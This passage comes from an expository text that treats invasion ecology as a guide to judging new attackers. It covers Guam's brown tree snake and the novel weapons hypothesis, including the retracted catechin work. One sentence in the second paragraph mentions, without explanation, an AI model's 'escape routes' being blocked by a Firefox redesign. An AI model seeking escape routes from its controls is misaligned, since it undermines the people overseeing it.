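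Kinship to known attackers is usually a better guide, and biologists can check it before the newcomer arrives. It works for the bandicoots and fits the results of Anton and colleagues. But relatives can smell different or hunt differently, so kinship is not always enough to predict how defenders will respond, even within one genus. Some Pacific island skinks respond to the smell of the Pacific rat, which they have lived with for thousands of years, but not to the smell of the ship rat, which belongs to the same genus. In another study, skinks on an island with a long history of Pacific rats did avoid ship rats.

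The best measure is whether the defenders' existing responses work, because their survival depends directly on that. Sih and colleagues suggest breaking an attack into stages: how often the two sides meet, whether the prey recognise the danger, and whether their response stops the attack. Mudsnails recognise the danger but their response fails, which checking only origin or kinship would miss. The same test can show that a new attacker is less of a threat than it looks, as when Mozilla's earlier redesign of Firefox blocked one of the AI model's escape routes.

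This is also the hardest measure to obtain beforehand. Biologists can expose prey to a scent or a replica before the predator arrives, but that tests whether the prey recognise the predator, not whether they can escape it. A trial with live predators in a fenced area is more realistic, but it is risky for a rare species. It also shows only how the prey cope with a few predators, and a defence that works against a few cats may fail against hundreds.

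## Checking whether the attacker depends on its victims: the snake on Guam

In the fox-and-rabbit model, foxes can't exterminate rabbits because they run short of food first. The third check is whether a real attacker faces the same limit. The brown tree snake on Guam did not, since it wiped out most of the island's forest birds and was still common afterwards.

### From a stowaway to two million snakes

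The snake reached Guam around 1949. *Origin and Population Growth of the Brown Tree Snake, Boiga irregularis* (Rodda, Fritts and Conry, 1992) uses scale counts and transport records to trace it to the Admiralty Islands, about 1,500 kilometres to the south. Ships were bringing salvaged war equipment from there, some of which had stood in the jungle since the fighting. According to Rodda and Savidge, the snakes on Guam show no variation in the DNA inherited only from mothers, so all of them may descend from one female. By the early 1980s there were about 2 million, which means the population had doubled roughly every 1.75 years.

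Few people noticed the snake, because it hunts at night and lives mostly in trees. It spread outwards from the harbour, and a visiting specialist caught one at the northern tip of the island in 1968, but residents there didn't notice any until around 1982. Rodda and colleagues found that its numbers in each area peaked a decade or more after it arrived. At one northern site in 1985 there were about 100 snakes per hectare, or one for every 10-by-10-metre square. Large snakes elsewhere average about 2 per hectare.

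### The disease that was not there

Birds vanished first from the south of the island, in the 1950s and 1960s. According to TIEE, a collection of teaching material from the Ecological Society of America, the popular explanations in the 1980s were disease and leftover wartime pesticides.

Disease was a sensible guess, since biologists suspected blood parasites of causing the decline of Hawaii's native birds. *Was disease involved in the decimation of Guam's avifauna?* (Savidge, Sileo and Siegfried, 1992) reports finding no such parasites in blood from 260 birds on Guam. The study surveyed 402 birds, 112 of them dead, and the most common cause of death was injury, mainly from cars and predators.

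A survey can miss a disease that kills quickly, because the sick birds die before anyone catches them. Savidge (1986) avoided this problem with an experiment, described in *The Role of Disease and Predation in The Decline of Guam's Avifauna*. She took 186 birds from the US mainland and the nearby island of Saipan to places where native birds still lived. She exposed 106 to possible carriers of disease and protected the other 80. About a third of the birds also got a drug that weakens the immune system. The exposed birds did not die at a significantly higher rate than the protected ones.

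Pesticides don't fit the timing of the extinctions well. Fritts and Rodda report that people spread heavy doses of DDT and similar chemicals on Guam for several decades after the war, but contamination should have been falling before most of the extinctions, which happened in the 1980s. Habitat loss is a poor explanation too, except for wetland birds. Typhoons hit the island so often that its forest species had long coped with damaged forest, and no species died out because of the wartime destruction.

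The evidence for the snake was much better. In *Extinction of an Island Forest Avifauna by an Introduced Snake*, Savidge (1987) showed that the birds' range had shrunk as the snake's grew. She also set out traps baited with birds. Snakes took many of the bait birds where wild birds had declined, and few or none where wild birds were stable. Nearby islands without the snake had kept their birds.

The most direct test would have been to remove the snakes from a forest and see whether its native birds recovered, but nobody could run it once hardly any birds were left. Still, for a disease to have caused the decline instead, it would have had to spread across the island along with the snake, spare the neighbouring islands and leave no trace in hundreds of birds.

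### What disappeared, and in what order

The losses moved north with the snakes. By the 1970s the island's wildlife agency had stopped its bird and bat surveys in the south because there were no native birds or mammals left to count. Small birds usually went first. The Guam rail, a larger bird that lives on the ground, and the Mariana fruit bat lasted about a decade longer in any one place. Fritts and Rodda give the position in 1998:

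| Native animals | Species | Still present in 1998 | Exterminated by the snake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest birds | 13 | 3 | Probably 9 |
| Seabirds | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Bats | 3 | 1 | Unclear |
| Reptiles | 10–12 | 6 | 3–5 |

The remaining forest bird, a megapode, had disappeared for other reasons. Rodda and Savidge's later figure of 10 out of 12 forest birds presumably leaves out the megapode and adds the Mariana crow, which had fewer than 20 birds left in 1998.

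The evidence that the snake caused the losses is weaker for the other animals. Two of the bats disappeared before anyone had recorded enough to say why. The pelagic gecko became rare on Guam and vanished from Saipan and Tinian, which had no snakes at the time. All three islands had an introduced shrew that eats lizards. On Rota, which had neither shrews nor snakes, the gecko stayed fairly common, so the shrew is the more likely cause of its decline.

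The Guam rail and the Guam kingfisher survived in captivity. The Nature Conservancy's *The Sihek (Guam Kingfisher) Finds Hope on Palmyra Atoll* reports that the kingfisher is now breeding in the wild for the first time in nearly 40 years, on an atoll 1,000 miles south of Hawaii.

### Why the snakes did not starve

The snakes went hungry as most of their native prey disappeared in the early 1980s, and they became abruptly thinner all over the island. In the north, many adult females died between 1985 and 1990 and few young snakes joined the population. By 1988, snake density at the northern site had fallen to about 30% of its 1985 level.

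The decline did not continue, though it looks like the start of the correction in the fox-and-rabbit model. Even 30 snakes per hectare is about 15 times the average for large snakes, and by the mid-1990s the island's snakes had settled at roughly half their peak density.

Other food kept them going. Ecologists call it alternative prey when a predator can live on one species while it exterminates another. Fritts and Rodda estimated what was available in the forests of northern Guam in 1995:

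| Prey | Kilograms per hectare | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Curious skink | 16 | Introduced after the war |
| Blue-tailed skink | 6 | Native |
| Black rat | 3 | Introduced in prehistory |
| House gecko | 2.5 | Probably introduced in prehistory |
| Mourning gecko | 2.5 | Native |
| Mutilating gecko | 0.5 | Probably introduced in prehistory |
| Polynesian rat | 0.2 | Introduced before the war |

This comes to about 31 kilograms of prey for every 3 kilograms of snake, and the prey also breed much faster than the snakes. Introduced species make up over 70% of the prey. Fritts and Rodda conclude that if the snakes had depended on native species alone, they would have had virtually nothing to eat in northern Guam in 1985.

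Skinks withstood the snakes well. In one type of forest, researchers counted about 13,200 skinks per hectare where there were neither snakes nor shrews and 8,850 where there were snakes, so the snakes cut their numbers by only about a third.

Young snakes eat only small lizards. A report from the US National Academies suggests that in the snake's native range, too few young survive to adulthood for the population to become dense. On islands like Guam, small lizards are so plentiful that many more young snakes grow large enough to eat birds. But small lizards are a poor diet for adults, and the share of snakes on Guam that were mature fell from 48% in the early 1980s to about 25% after 1986.

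The snakes also changed how they hunted. They had hunted at night in the trees, but skinks live on the ground and are active by day. Before 1988 researchers saw little snake activity on the ground, but within a few years it was normal in some places, and nearly half of all movement was by day. The times of power cuts also shifted, because snakes can short-circuit electrical equipment when they climb it.

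### Adding other food to the model

A small change to the fox-and-rabbit equations shows why alternative prey is so dangerous. Let N be the number of native birds and P the number of snakes. The birds change at the rate

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K) − aPN

where r is the growth rate of the bird population when it is small and K is the number of birds the island can support. The constant a measures how good one snake is at finding and killing birds, so aP is the rate at which each bird risks being eaten. If lizards and rats supply nearly all the snakes' food, P stays the same however few birds remain.

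Suppose r is 0.2 a year, K is 1,000 birds and a is 0.01. If other food supports 10 snakes, aP is 0.1. The birds settle where growth equals losses, at

N = K(1 − aP/r) = 1,000 × (1 − 0.1/0.2) = 500

or half their former number. If other food supports 30 snakes, aP is 0.3. Even a tiny bird population, with all the space and food it could want, grows at only 0.2 a year and loses 0.3, so it keeps shrinking. Starting from 1,000, the birds would be down to the last one in about 58 years.

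Without the other food, the snakes in the model need at least 100 birds to maintain their numbers. When there are fewer than 100 birds, the snakes decline until there are few enough for the birds to recover. The two populations swing for a while, then settle at 100 birds and 18 snakes.

| Snakes' food | Snakes | aP | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little other food | 10 | 0.1 | 500 |
| Plenty of other food | 30 | 0.3 | 0 |
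| Birds only | 18 | 0.18 | 100 |

A snake that depends on birds can still be a disaster for them, and in this example it eliminates 90% of them. But it can't wipe them out unless one of the population swings happens to kill the last few. Otherwise, the birds die out only if other food can support more than r/a snakes, which is 20 here.

The model assumes that a stays the same as birds become rare. If snakes stopped looking for birds once there were few to find, a would fall and some birds might survive. Guam's snakes seem to have taken birds they came across while hunting other prey, so rarity gave the birds little protection. Kastner, Goetz and colleagues found in *Gape‐limited invasive predator frequently kills avian prey* (2024) that the snakes also kill birds they can't eat. Of 171 young starlings killed by snakes, 82 were left unswallowed, usually with saliva on their heads, so their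 deaths reduced the bird population without feeding the snakes.

Estimates suggest that Guam is far beyond the threshold. *Predation thresholds for reintroduction of native avifauna* (McElderry, Paxton and colleagues, 2022) simulated reintroducing seven bird species and found that the present level of predation may be about 10,000 times what the birds could withstand. The original populations could probably have withstood more, because small founding populations are especially fragile. But even if the estimate is far too high, the forest would still be deadly for the birds.

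### Four explanations that multiply

Fritts and Rodda weighed four explanations for the scale of the losses, and one of them, the lack of shared history between the snake and its prey, has good support. Almost every native species disappeared or nearly did, while no introduced species is known to have died out on the island in the same period. Fritts and Rodda think the introduced prey survived because they had evolved with similar predators. In the one behavioural test they cite, introduced house geckos avoided the site of a simulated attack 76% of the time, compared with 37% for native mourning geckos.

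Yet the less wary mourning gecko is one of the few native animals still common on Guam, perhaps because it is so small that only the youngest snakes are interested in it. Experience with snakes did not always help, either. The green anole, a lizard from North America, comes from a region with plenty of snakes, but it sleeps on the ends of twigs, where the brown tree snake searches at night. At one site, anoles made up 52% of the lizards that snakes had eaten but only 4.3% of those that researchers caught, and nobody found them there after 1985. Some introduced species may have survived simply because they breed fast.

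Alternative prey is also well supported and, unlike naivety, explains how the snakes stayed so numerous after the birds had gone. But the other prey declined too. Shrews fell from about 15 per hectare in the early 1960s to fewer than one in the 1990s, and Savidge found 94% fewer small mammals than others had trapped in the same fields before the snakes came. The snakes could outlast the collapse of any one kind of prey because they ate so many kinds.

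The snake's own abilities explain less of the damage on Guam than one might expect. It climbs exceptionally well and hunts at night, when most small birds can't safely fly away, but at least 20 related species share these traits. It also lays only a few eggs at a time. *The disappearance of Guam's wildlife* (Rodda, Fritts and Chiszar, 1997) describes its capacity to reproduce as unremarkable and attributes its success on the island mainly to very high survival. Many other snakes might have done the same damage there.

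Guam was not especially fragile either. Its mild climate and dense lizard populations are common on tropical islands. Lizards average about 16 kilograms per hectare in simple island communities, compared with 0.6 in tropical mainland ones. Guam's birds had also lived with people for more than 3,000 years, and probably with rats for much of that time, so they could survive some predators.

The four explanations fit together in the model. Naive birds and a snake that climbs well both raise *a*, while introduced prey and dense island lizards both raise *P*. Because losses depend on *a* multiplied by *P*, doubling one and tripling the other makes predation six times as heavy. Either change alone may not be fatal. If *r* is 0.2 and *aP* starts at 0.05, the population would survive if *aP* doubled to 0.1 or tripled to 0.15, but not if both changes together raised it to 0.3.

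Naivety and alternative prey seem most important, because the other two conditions are common to many snakes and islands. Fritts and Rodda's account could be tested if the brown tree snake reaches Palau, a Pacific island group with native snakes that eat birds. Rodda and Savidge expect Palau to suffer less than its neighbours if that happens.

### Where the survivors nest

Two native forest birds still live on Guam, the Micronesian starling and the island swiftlet. Both have refuges where they can breed because snakes seldom get there, and neither species seems to have survived by responding better to snakes.

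Swiftlets glue their nests to cave ceilings. Brown tree snakes can climb rough cave walls and strike accurately in total darkness, and swiftlets disappeared from one cave after another. By 1998 a few hundred birds remained in a single cave whose ceiling was too smooth for the snakes to cross. *Landscape-level bird loss increases the prevalence of honeydew-producing insects and non-native ants* later reported swiftlets in three caves.

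The starling survived in town. Savidge found that prey had refuges only in urban areas, on concrete or metal structures, and in savanna. In 1998 the largest group of starlings numbered about 50. Kastner and colleagues now estimate the population at around 1,500, mostly on an air base in the north, where the birds nest in lamp posts, metal typhoon shutters and nest boxes.

The refuge protects the nests much better than the young birds that leave them. Kastner and colleagues tracked 461 fledglings by radio and recorded 294 deaths, 58% of them caused by snakes and 30% by cats. Kastner found in *Ecology and conservation of the Såli* that fledglings survived no better where people trapped and poisoned snakes on the base. Safe nest sites therefore probably explain more of the starling's survival than snake control does.

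Body size gave weaker protection. Adult rails were too large for many snakes to swallow and lasted longer than the small birds, but the species still disappeared from the wild on Guam. Birds that can defend themselves but not their eggs eventually die of old age without replacing themselves. The fruit bat was also failing to replace itself in 1998, when just over 100 adults remained and almost no young had joined them for more than ten years.

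A refuge can save a population even if it protects only part of it. Suppose that half of the birds in the model with 30 snakes are always out of reach. The average loss falls from 0.3 to 0.15, which is below the growth rate of 0.2, and the birds settle at 250 instead of dying out. The calculation assumes that birds move freely between safe and dangerous places and that the refuge stays large enough for half of them. A few lamp posts can't shelter half the birds in a whole forest. *Suppression of invasive Brown Treesnakes and reintroduction of native avifauna on Guam* (McElderry, Paxton and colleagues, 2023) concludes that birds could persist in Guam's forests only if people removed nearly all the snakes.

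### Making the check in advance

The check is whether the attacker weakens as its victims disappear, and whether enough of the victims can live where it seldom reaches them. A list of what the attacker eats doesn't show how much it depends on each species. A predator may eat ten species and still depend on one of them, or it may live comfortably on lizards and eat birds only occasionally. It is more useful to estimate how many attackers would remain if the threatened species were already gone, and whether that many could still kill the last survivors faster than the survivors breed.

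A refuge that protects only the adult defenders delays their extinction without preventing it. For the population to last, the defenders must be able to breed there, and their young must survive long enough to replace them.

Someone on Guam in the 1950s could have partly checked whether the snake depended on its victims. Its diet of lizards, birds and mammals and the island's supply of small lizards were signs that the snake might survive after wiping out some of its prey. But the curious skink, later the snakes' most important food, had barely arrived, if it was there at all. A forecast based on the food available in 1955 would have been too optimistic by 1980, although the snake itself was the same.

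## Checking that the new weapon is the cause: the novel weapons hypothesis

For years, people on Guam blamed disease and pesticides for the loss of birds that the brown tree snake was eating. The opposite mistake is to blame a newcomer's unusual weapon for damage that has another cause. This makes forecasts unreliable, because a weapon that didn't cause the first disaster is no reason to expect a second. It also leads to the wrong remedy. Land managers can sow poison-tolerant plants against a weed that spreads by poisoning its neighbours, but if the weed spreads because nothing eats it, they would do better to release insects that eat it.

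The novel weapons hypothesis holds that some invasive plants succeed because their new neighbours have no evolved tolerance to their chemicals. It shows how hard it is to check that a new weapon is the cause of an invader's success. Allelopathy is any effect that one plant has on another by releasing chemicals. *Effect of allelopathy on plant performance* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea of allelopathy to the Greek philosopher Theophrastus, who noticed in about 300 BC that chickpeas "exhaust" the soil and destroy weeds.

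### The hypothesis and its main rival

The ecologist Ragan Callaway and his co-authors developed the hypothesis between 2000 and 2004. In *Novel weapons*, Callaway and Ridenour (2004) try to explain why some plants are scarce at home but dominant abroad. They suggest that a plant's old neighbours have had time to evolve tolerance to the chemicals from its roots, while plants on another continent encounter those chemicals for the first time. The chemicals may help the plant take up phosphorus or resist microbes, and harm only neighbours that have no tolerance, so they need not have evolved as weapons.

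If a plant has a novel weapon, it should harm its new neighbours more than its old ones, and removing the chemical should shrink the difference. A plant that is simply a strong competitor should harm both groups about equally.

The main rival explanation is enemy release. When people carry a plant to another continent, they usually leave behind the insects and diseases that specialise in attacking it, while the native plants around it still have theirs. In one version, the introduced plant then evolves to put less of its resources into defence and more into growth.

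Both explanations predict that the plant will do better abroad than at home, so we can't distinguish them by comparing its numbers on the two continents. An experiment in pots without insects or diseases can help, because enemy release then gives no reason for the plant to harm new neighbours more than old ones.

Callaway and Ridenour accepted that enemy release explains some invasions, but doubted that it explains the success of spotted knapweed, a European plant that had spread over more than 7 million acres of the United States. People had released 13 species of insect to control it, without success. This is fairly weak evidence against enemy release, because the insects may never have become numerous enough, and knapweed may also have escaped diseases.

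The enemy release hypothesis also has problems. *When the novelty wears off* (2025) cites recent evidence suggesting that invasive plants often accumulate enemies that attack many species, and argues that these enemies can help the invader by spilling over onto other plants. Enemy release and novel weapons are also compatible, since a plant could both escape its enemies and poison its neighbours.

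### The first knapweed experiments

Diffuse knapweed, a relative of spotted knapweed, is native to Europe and Asia and has invaded western North America. Callaway and Aschehoug saw it growing in the foothills of the Caucasus alongside close relatives of the plants it displaces in America. They collected seeds there and grew the knapweed in sand, either with grasses from the Caucasus or with related American species. They mixed activated carbon into the sand in some pots to soak up many of the chemicals that roots release.

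The knapweed suppressed the American plants about 70% more than the Caucasian ones. If a Caucasian grass lost 20% of its growth, for example, its American relative would lose about 34%. Carbon sharply reduced the harm to the American plants but not to the Caucasian ones. The hypothesis predicts both results.

The knapweed also reduced how much phosphorus the American plants took up, and carbon did not change this. Part of its advantage may therefore have been ordinary competition for nutrients.

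Jorge Vivanco, a plant scientist at Colorado State University, and his colleagues then identified a chemical from the roots, 8-hydroxyquinoline, which suppressed American species about 30% more than Caucasian ones in pots of field soil. Results from an unrelated plant, bilberry, also fit the prediction. Bilberry is a common shrub in the conifer forests of Europe and Asia, and it generally had stronger chemical effects on a North American spruce than on the spruce it had long grown alongside. Callaway and Ridenour still conceded that there was little unambiguous evidence for the hypothesis.

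### Catechin, the weapon that researchers could not find again

The most famous evidence came from spotted knapweed. Colorado State University (2002) announced that Vivanco had isolated the plant's "secret weapon", a chemical called catechin, and that his team was already using it to kill other weeds. The roots release catechin in two mirror-image forms. The team reported that one, (−)-catechin, was poisonous to plants and the other killed microbes.

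A year later, Bais, Vepachedu, Callaway, Vivanco and colleagues made a fuller case in *Science* with *Allelopathy and exotic plant invasion* (2003). They reported that (−)-catechin, at natural concentrations, inhibited the germination and growth of native plants in field soil. European grasses resisted it better than American grasses of the same genus. The Scientist's *Phytotoxins clear the way* added that American soil contained more than twice as much catechin as soil in the plant's native range. The evidence seemed complete, and more than 1,000 later publications cited the paper.

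Other researchers found much less of the chemical. *Catechin–metal interactions as a mechanism for conditional allelopathy* (Pollock, Callaway and colleagues, 2009) lists the concentrations that different teams had measured from knapweed roots. Bais and colleagues had reported 83 to 185 micrograms per millilitre. Amy Blair's team found between 0 and 2.4, so Bais's lowest figure was about 35 times Blair's highest. Unpublished measurements by Callaway and Pollock ranged from 0 to 33.

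The soil results were no better. In 2005 researchers sampled three Montana sites long infested with knapweed. Every soil core contained catechin at only two of the sites, and only in August. Even then the level was nearly a thousand times lower than the dose reported to slow the growth of a sensitive native plant. In 2007 Vivanco himself co-authored a more extensive study, which concluded that "high catechin concentrations rarely occur" in soil where the plant grows.

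Pollock and colleagues argued in defence that the standard method detects only pure catechin, which reacts with oxygen and metals in soil. They dissolved catechin in a buffer, with or without a metal, and measured how much pure catechin remained after 21 days.

| Added to the solution | After about 1 hour (µg/mL) | After 21 days (µg/mL) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 978 | 606 |
| Calcium | 966 | 738 |
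| Magnesium | 958 | 514 |
| Lead | 953 | 293 |
| Iron | 851 | 78 |
| Copper | 738 | Undetectable |

Extraction was also a problem. When they poured the solution without added metals onto clean sand and sampled it immediately, they recovered only 8 of every 85 micrograms. Some of the compounds that catechin forms with metals were more poisonous than catechin itself, and others were less so. A low reading therefore doesn't prove that the soil is harmless.

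But this doesn't show that the original claim was right, because hidden catechin could explain why later readings were low, but not why the first ones were so high. Pollock and colleagues also started from solutions of 1,000 micrograms per millilitre, more than five times the highest figure anyone had reported from roots. Their lower-dose seedling test still used 300 micrograms per millilitre. Such experiments show how catechin can affect a plant, but they don't establish how knapweed affects its neighbours.

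A better explanation for the high readings emerged in 2009, when Tiffany Weir and Vivanco retracted *Intraspecific and Interspecific Interactions Mediated by a Phytotoxin, (-)-Catechin*, an earlier paper they had written with Bais. Their laboratory had found catechin in experimental blanks, samples that should have contained none. Some of the catechin they had bought was contaminated with 2,4-D, a common weedkiller. They could not be sure they had used a clean batch, so they called the results of their toxicity tests "meaningless".

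The problems went beyond contamination. Retraction Watch's *NSF investigation of high-profile plant retractions ends in two debarments* (2015) reports that collaborators had begun to doubt the work by October 2004, because batches of the root chemicals differed in colour and smell. A university investigation later concluded that Harsh Bais, who had worked in Vivanco's laboratory, had intentionally fabricated and falsified data, and that Vivanco had kept using the results after learning that they were false. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) temporarily barred both from its funding. Bais denied all the allegations and quoted the NSF's statement that the misconduct "was not intentional". Vivanco said that he disagreed with aspects of the outcome.

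The *Science* paper was corrected but never retracted. *Soil Biota Reduce Allelopathic Effects of the Invasive Eupatorium adenophorum* reports that the correction described the high and consistent soil levels as irreproducible. Vivanco eventually had seven papers retracted, not all of them about catechin. The seventh was a 2005 catechin paper. Retraction Watch's *Sample tampering leads to plant scientist's 7th retraction* reports that an investigation found a third party had intentionally fabricated data from soil samples.

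Callaway's group still defended a narrower claim, that catechin harms some plants under some conditions. *Phytotoxic Effects of (±)-Catechin In vitro, in Soil, and in the Field* lists experiments in which catechin harmed plants in the laboratory, in field soil and outdoors. Pollock and colleagues reported that the effect varied even within one site. Catechin greatly reduced the growth of prairie smoke, a native wildflower, in open grassland but had no effect on it at the same concentration under nearby Douglas firs. Bais pointed to at least 20 papers by other groups reporting that catechin is poisonous and that knapweed releases it.

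Both of those things can be true even if catechin is not the cause of the invasion. Many substances are poisonous in a large enough dose, and nobody has shown that knapweed regularly releases enough catechin to be poisonous.

### Garlic mustard and the maples that grew well

Garlic mustard, a European plant that has invaded North American forests, became the other standard example. Its suspected weapons are glucosinolates, the compounds that give mustard its sharp taste. Researchers proposed that these compounds harm soil fungi that live in tree roots and help feed the trees.

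Robert Colautti, an ecologist at Queen's University in Canada, describes the early evidence in *Glucosinolates are probably not novel weapons that promote invasion by Alliaria petiolata*. In one study, a single garlic mustard seedling in a small pot of field soil stopped the fungi from germinating and colonising the roots of young sugar maples, which ended up more than 75% smaller. A second study found that the plant suppressed North American soil microbes much more than European ones, as the hypothesis predicts.

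Callaway and Ridenour report a more awkward result from an early test on seeds. Garlic mustard from American populations greatly reduced the germination of an American wildflower and had no effect on a related European one. But garlic mustard from Europe harmed both about equally. If the European wildflower had evolved tolerance to garlic mustard by growing alongside it, European garlic mustard should have harmed it less than it harmed the American one.

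Colautti's group expected to find a weapon and planned to identify the genes behind it. The researchers collected 22 inbred lines of garlic mustard from across its North American range and grew a generation of each in the same conditions to reduce the effect of differences between the original sites. They then grew the next generation alone, with other garlic mustard or with a young sugar maple, in a greenhouse and later outdoors. They used soil from a place that garlic mustard had not invaded.

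The maples grew well beside the plant. The group found no significant effect of glucosinolates on the fungi's association with roots, and plant lines that invested relatively more in glucosinolates were weaker competitors. The experiment did not include European soil, so it could not directly repeat the comparison between continents. But that comparison matters much less if the plant does little harm to American fungi.

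The results also suggest how earlier researchers could have been misled. Honor (2023), in *Data and reproducible code for Honor et al*, gives an earlier version of the analysis, in which plants that made more glucosinolates also tended to make more chlorophyll, the green pigment that captures light. Plants that made a lot of both held back the maples. Someone who measured only glucosinolates could therefore conclude that they were poisoning the trees, when the plants were just more vigorous. Once the analysis separated glucosinolates from chlorophyll, maples grew better alongside plants that invested relatively more in glucosinolates.

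Cause and effect may even run the other way. The Colautti Lab suggests on social media that strong competition reduces a plant's glucosinolates. If so, a plant would contain more of them because its rivals were struggling.

One experiment can't rule out that garlic mustard harms fungi in some soils. But the reported effect was that the fungi disappeared completely and maples grew to less than a quarter of their normal size. An effect that large should have been obvious in an experiment with plants from across the invaded range.

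### What the pooled studies show

The hypothesis can hold for other plants even if two well-known examples fail. Zhang and colleagues therefore pooled 384 studies of allelopathy, with 16,810 results. On average, chemicals from one plant reduced the performance of another by 25%. The effect was stronger between distantly related plants, perhaps because their chemicals have less in common. Researchers also exposed native plants to water in which they had soaked pieces of other plants. The native plants suffered more when the pieces came from established foreign plants than when they came from other native plants.

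*Meta-analytic evidence that allelopathy may increase the success and impact of invasive grasses* (Singh and Daehler, 2023) compared native and foreign grasses using 524 results from 23 studies. Singh and Daehler measured each effect as a log ratio, R, which compares a plant's growth or germination with and without the grass's chemicals. Paolucci and colleagues used a similar ratio for prey numbers.

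Foreign grasses suppressed native plants by 22%, compared with 11% for native grasses, according to the paper's abstract. The average R values in its results, −0.27 and −0.14, correspond to slightly higher figures of 24% and 13%. The difference was statistically significant. As in the larger synthesis, suppression was stronger when the plants were more distantly related.

These comparisons test whether foreign plants harm natives more than other natives do, which is not quite Callaway's prediction that the same invader harms its new neighbours more than its old ones. Zhang and colleagues left out five studies that tested invaders on plants from the invaders' home range, including the first knapweed experiment, because it was unclear which plants should count as native. The foreign plants in these comparisons might also do more harm simply because people tend to study the worst ones.

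If unfamiliar chemicals do more harm, native grasses should also strongly suppress foreign plants, which have never been exposed to the natives' chemicals. Yet Singh and Daehler found that native grasses suppressed foreign plants by only about 5%, which was not significantly different from zero, and suppressed other natives more. Unfamiliarity alone therefore doesn't predict which plants will be suppressed. Perhaps invaders are unusually tough, because fragile newcomers rarely survive long enough to be studied.

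### How the average and the failed cases can both be right

The pooled results don't depend on the two failed cases. Singh and Daehler's comparison between donors covers only grasses, so it excludes knapweed and garlic mustard. Zhang and colleagues excluded experiments that applied a single purified chemical, such as the tests of purchased catechin. The failure of the catechin work is therefore no reason to reject the averages, which don't support the claims about catechin either.

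An average across hundreds of plants can show that allelopathy is common without showing that it played a part in a particular invasion. Most of the pooled experiments were also unlike a real meadow. Zhang and colleagues found stronger effects when researchers mixed dead plant material into the soil, and weaker ones when they used soil in which the suspected plant had grown. Effects were also stronger at higher concentrations and weaker in longer experiments.

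A modest effect may also be too small to explain a takeover. By Singh and Daehler's figures, a native plant reaches 78% of its normal growth under the influence of a foreign grass and 89% under that of a native one. Replacing the native grass with the foreign one therefore reduces the plant's growth by about 12% (1 − 0.78/0.89). That is far less than the 75% loss that made garlic mustard famous, though even a small disadvantage could matter over many generations.

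Ecologists still disagree about what remains of the hypothesis. Colautti and Antunes (2025) reviewed the evidence in *A critical reassessment of the novel weapons hypothesis and allelopathy*, and Colautti's group summed up the result as "very good reason to be skeptical". But *Plant–Insect Interactions in Biological Invasions* presents the hypothesis as a viable explanation and extends it to insects and soil animals. One of its examples, the Mexican sunflower, is a poor one because the plant forms dense stands in its native Central America as well as where it has invaded, so a novel weapon isn't needed to explain its dominance in new places.

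The pooled evidence makes novel weapons a reasonable suspicion for a new invader. It is much too weak to settle any one case.

### Four tests of cause

Colautti and Antunes connect their reassessment to Koch's postulates, the 19th-century rules for deciding whether a microbe caused a disease. Doctors had to find the microbe in patients, isolate it, and show that it made a healthy animal ill, because a microbe may be present in a sick patient without causing the illness. Claims about new weapons need a similarly strict standard, and the plant cases suggest four tests.

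1. **Is the weapon present at an effective dose?** Researchers often put a chemical on filter paper and watch whether seedlings die. *Taking Ecological Function Seriously* argues that this is insufficient, because soil can bind the chemical and microbes can break it down before it reaches another plant. It applies this criticism to both catechin and 8-hydroxyquinoline. The measurements themselves also need checking. Blair, Weston and colleagues (2009), in *The importance of analytical techniques in allelopathy studies*, use catechin to show why researchers must validate their methods and include proper controls. A few blanks in 2002 might have saved years of work.

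2. **Does removing the weapon remove the advantage?** Activated carbon is useful here, but it can also change the soil. Suppose a native plant grows to 10 grams alone and 4 grams beside an invader, and that carbon raises the second figure to 6. The carbon seems to have removed some of the poison. But if it also raises the growth of a plant on its own from 10 grams to 15, the invader still causes a 60% loss, and the carbon has only improved the soil. The experiment therefore needs pots with carbon and no invader.

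3. **Do experienced defenders resist it?** If old neighbours suffer as much as new ones, the weapon may be powerful, but its novelty isn't what makes it so. Comparing closely related plants from the two regions helps to rule out other differences between them. It is also worth testing attackers from both regions, since it was garlic mustard from Europe that spoiled the neat result with the wildflowers.

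4. **Do rival causes explain the result?** In California, people had attributed bare ground around certain shrubs to chemicals from the shrubs. In 1970 Bruce Bartholomew fenced out birds and mammals with wire and found that this could offset the supposed chemical effect. Animals had been eating the seeds and young plants. Enemy release, greater vigour and competition for nutrients are the obvious rivals for an invasive plant.

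A claim should pass all four tests, because each one misses something. The first diffuse knapweed experiment did well on the second and third, but the phosphorus result left another possible cause, and sand is a poor guide to the dose in real soil. Catechin failed the first test, so the reported tolerance of European grasses to it could no longer explain much.

The same tests apply to weapons other than chemicals. Suppose break-ins at small firms double in the year that criminals acquire a new AI hacking tool. Investigators would first look for traces of the tool in the break-ins. They could then see whether attacks fell where firms had blocked it, and whether firms that had trained against similar tools suffered less. They would also have to check whether the firms had cut their security staff that year, or had merely become better at noticing break-ins.

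A forecaster will rarely have all these answers in advance. Laboratory evidence that a weapon can do harm justifies some concern, but it should raise the forecast much less than evidence that the weapon works at realistic doses against the defenders in question. A failed test of the weapon doesn't prove that the newcomer is harmless, since spotted knapweed spread over its 7 million acres whether or not catechin helped.

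## Estimating whether the defenders can adapt in time

Victims that evolve fast enough can preserve the balance even against an attacker that is new to them, has plenty of other food and carries an effective weapon. Biologists call it evolutionary rescue when a declining population recovers because resistant individuals spread before it dies out.

In 1995 Richard Gomulkiewicz and Robert Holt modelled rescue as a race. *Conservation Implications of Niche Conservatism and Evolution in Heterogeneous Environments*, also by Holt and Gomulkiewicz, explains how it works. After a sudden change, the average individual no longer replaces itself, so the population shrinks. Meanwhile, better-adapted individuals make up a growing share of it. Once they are common enough, the population grows again, so a graph of a rescued population's size over time is U-shaped.

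The danger is at the bottom of the U, where the population is smallest. Below some critical size, chance events can wipe out even a well-adapted population, so defenders can die out while evolving in the right direction. In the model, even a moderate change puts a rare species at risk, and a severe change puts a large population at risk too.

### The chance that a new mutation saves them

Orr and Unckless (2008), in *Population Extinction and the Genetics of Adaptation*, worked out the chance of rescue when no individual is resistant at the start. In slightly different notation, it is approximately

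P = 1 − exp(−2sNu/d)

where N is the starting population and d is the fraction by which it shrinks each generation. The mutation rate u is the chance that a newborn carries a new mutation for resistance, and s is the rate at which resistant individuals multiply per generation.

The total number of individuals across all generations until extinction is N + N(1 − d) + N(1 − d)² + …, or N/d. About Nu/d of them will be resistant mutants. Most new mutations disappear by chance because their first few carriers happen to die young or leave no offspring, and only a fraction of about 2s start a lasting line. The expected number of lasting lines is therefore 2sNu/d, and the chance that there are none is exp(−2sNu/d).

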